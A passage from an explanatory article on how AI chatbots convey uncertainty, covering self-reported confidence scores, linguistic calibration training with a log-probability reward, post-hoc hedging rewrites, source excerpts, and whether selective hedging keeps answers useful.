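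Better confidence scores might have made the displays more useful. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncorrected scores to reflect what current systems would show. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to report their confidence in short answers to 99 trivia questions. The AUCs were 0.956 and 0.937, compared with about 0.6 for the readers tested by Steyvers and colleagues. Showing such scores could give readers information they lack, but the AUC estimates are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors.

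The scores were less helpful for longer text. DeepSeek's confidence scores for claims in short biographies averaged 92% when the claim was supported and 83% when it was contradicted, though only five were contradicted. Rewording the request for a score also moved between 4% and 9% of the trivia answers across an 80% threshold. A developer's wording could therefore affect whether a reader saw a "high confidence" label.

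### Training a model on readers' forecasts

Instead of adding a display, developers can train a model to write text that leads readers to accurate forecasts. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated answers to related questions. The training has two steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model combines them into one, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the new paragraph expresses high confidence in the first and mentions the second as a possibility. The original model then trains on these combined paragraphs.
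2. The model writes a new paragraph. A reader, simulated during training, uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model earns a higher reward when the reader gives more probability to the correct answer.

The reward in the second step is:

Reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and the chance of A is 60%. The table shows the average reward for text that leads the reader to each of three forecasts.

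| Reader's forecast for A | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 × ln 0.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 | −0.98 |

The reward is highest when the forecast matches the true chance. Sounding too sure lowers it much more than being slightly too cautious, so the training discourages the confident style that preference training may encourage.

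Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small, older model. In tests with human and simulated readers, their model was better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

A drawback of using this reward for summaries is that it depends on whether readers form accurate beliefs about the world, not about the source. It would favor a summary that corrected a mistaken article, even if the reader only wanted to know what the article said. To reward faithfulness, developers would have to base the questions on the source, for instance by asking how strongly a study supports its conclusion.

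Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust how confident an answer sounds after the model has written it, without retraining the model. In one version, their system measures the model's confidence by generating 20 answers to a question and counting how many share the most common meaning. It corrects this measure using questions on which the model's accuracy is known. It then retrieves hedging phrases that express about the same confidence, and a model uses them to rewrite the answer.

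When the system made the correction using questions from the same test set, calibration error fell by an average of 38% to 59%. But the readers were three language models, which had also rated how much confidence each hedging phrase expressed. The researchers compared these models with human ratings in a separate check, but they did not test the rewritten answers on people. Such a test matters because people and GPT-4o use "very likely" so differently.

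The numerical correction can improve calibration, but it normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. The rewritten text could still help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because unlike a plain answer, it shows how often the model repeated itself. But models can repeat wrong answers too. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts.

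### General warnings and source passages

The major chatbots already warn users that AI can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust. But these warnings are the same on every answer, so they can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check. Many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' own study already knew that AI makes mistakes and treated its answers as a starting point, but without an uncertainty display, participants still accepted 52% of the wrong answers.

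Readers can use sources to check individual claims. Research reviewed by Warren and colleagues found that opening the sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI answer but did not eliminate overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 paper on AI-supported fact-checking, notes that explanations and links can reduce overreliance, but that few people inspect the evidence.

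Showing the evidence inside the answer makes checking easier. In a fact-checking study cited by Warren and colleagues, people engaged more with evidence they could expand in place. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted short excerpts from the source, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page.

An excerpt beside the claim would be especially useful for catching changes in certainty. For example, readers could see that a summary has parents' happiness "is strongest" with their first child where the source has "may be strongest". But a single-sentence excerpt may leave out a caveat from the next paragraph or a study with the opposite result.

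Visible sources can make readers feel better informed even when they can't check them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, though nobody could open the icons, which were part of a screenshot.

Highlighting doubtful passages can also have mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced overreliance but made people reject correct answers more often. In another, highlighting text according to its factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust.

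### Whether more hedging makes answers less useful

Two objections to hedging are that it makes answers less useful and that readers will learn to ignore it. The 2023 medical experiment offers some evidence for the first. People who saw first-person hedges rated their intention to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. One person in the hedged group complained that the system was "very non-committal". Yet this group gave more correct answers, so people may dislike a tool that helps them.

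Confident errors can also drive users away. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated an answer and then learned whether it was right. When it was wrong, their trust fell by 0.57 points if they had seen a high-confidence sign and by 0.41 if they had seen a low-confidence one. An interviewee imagining a confident answer that turned out to be wrong said, "I would probably not use AI again."

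The second part of the objection, that readers will stop noticing hedges, remains largely untested. Participants saw one answer in the experiment by Warren and colleagues and eight in each of the medical experiments, but someone who uses a chatbot at work may see dozens a day. There is a real risk that readers will stop noticing hedges if every answer carries one.

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If the model hedges all 100, readers have to check every answer to find the errors. If it hedges only 20, including 8 of the wrong ones, 40% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others (2 of 80). Readers can then find 8 of the 10 errors by checking just the 20 hedged answers. The objection is therefore a good argument against hedging everything, but not against hedging selectively. It is also a poor reason to remove the source's own hedges, which are part of the source's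 findings.
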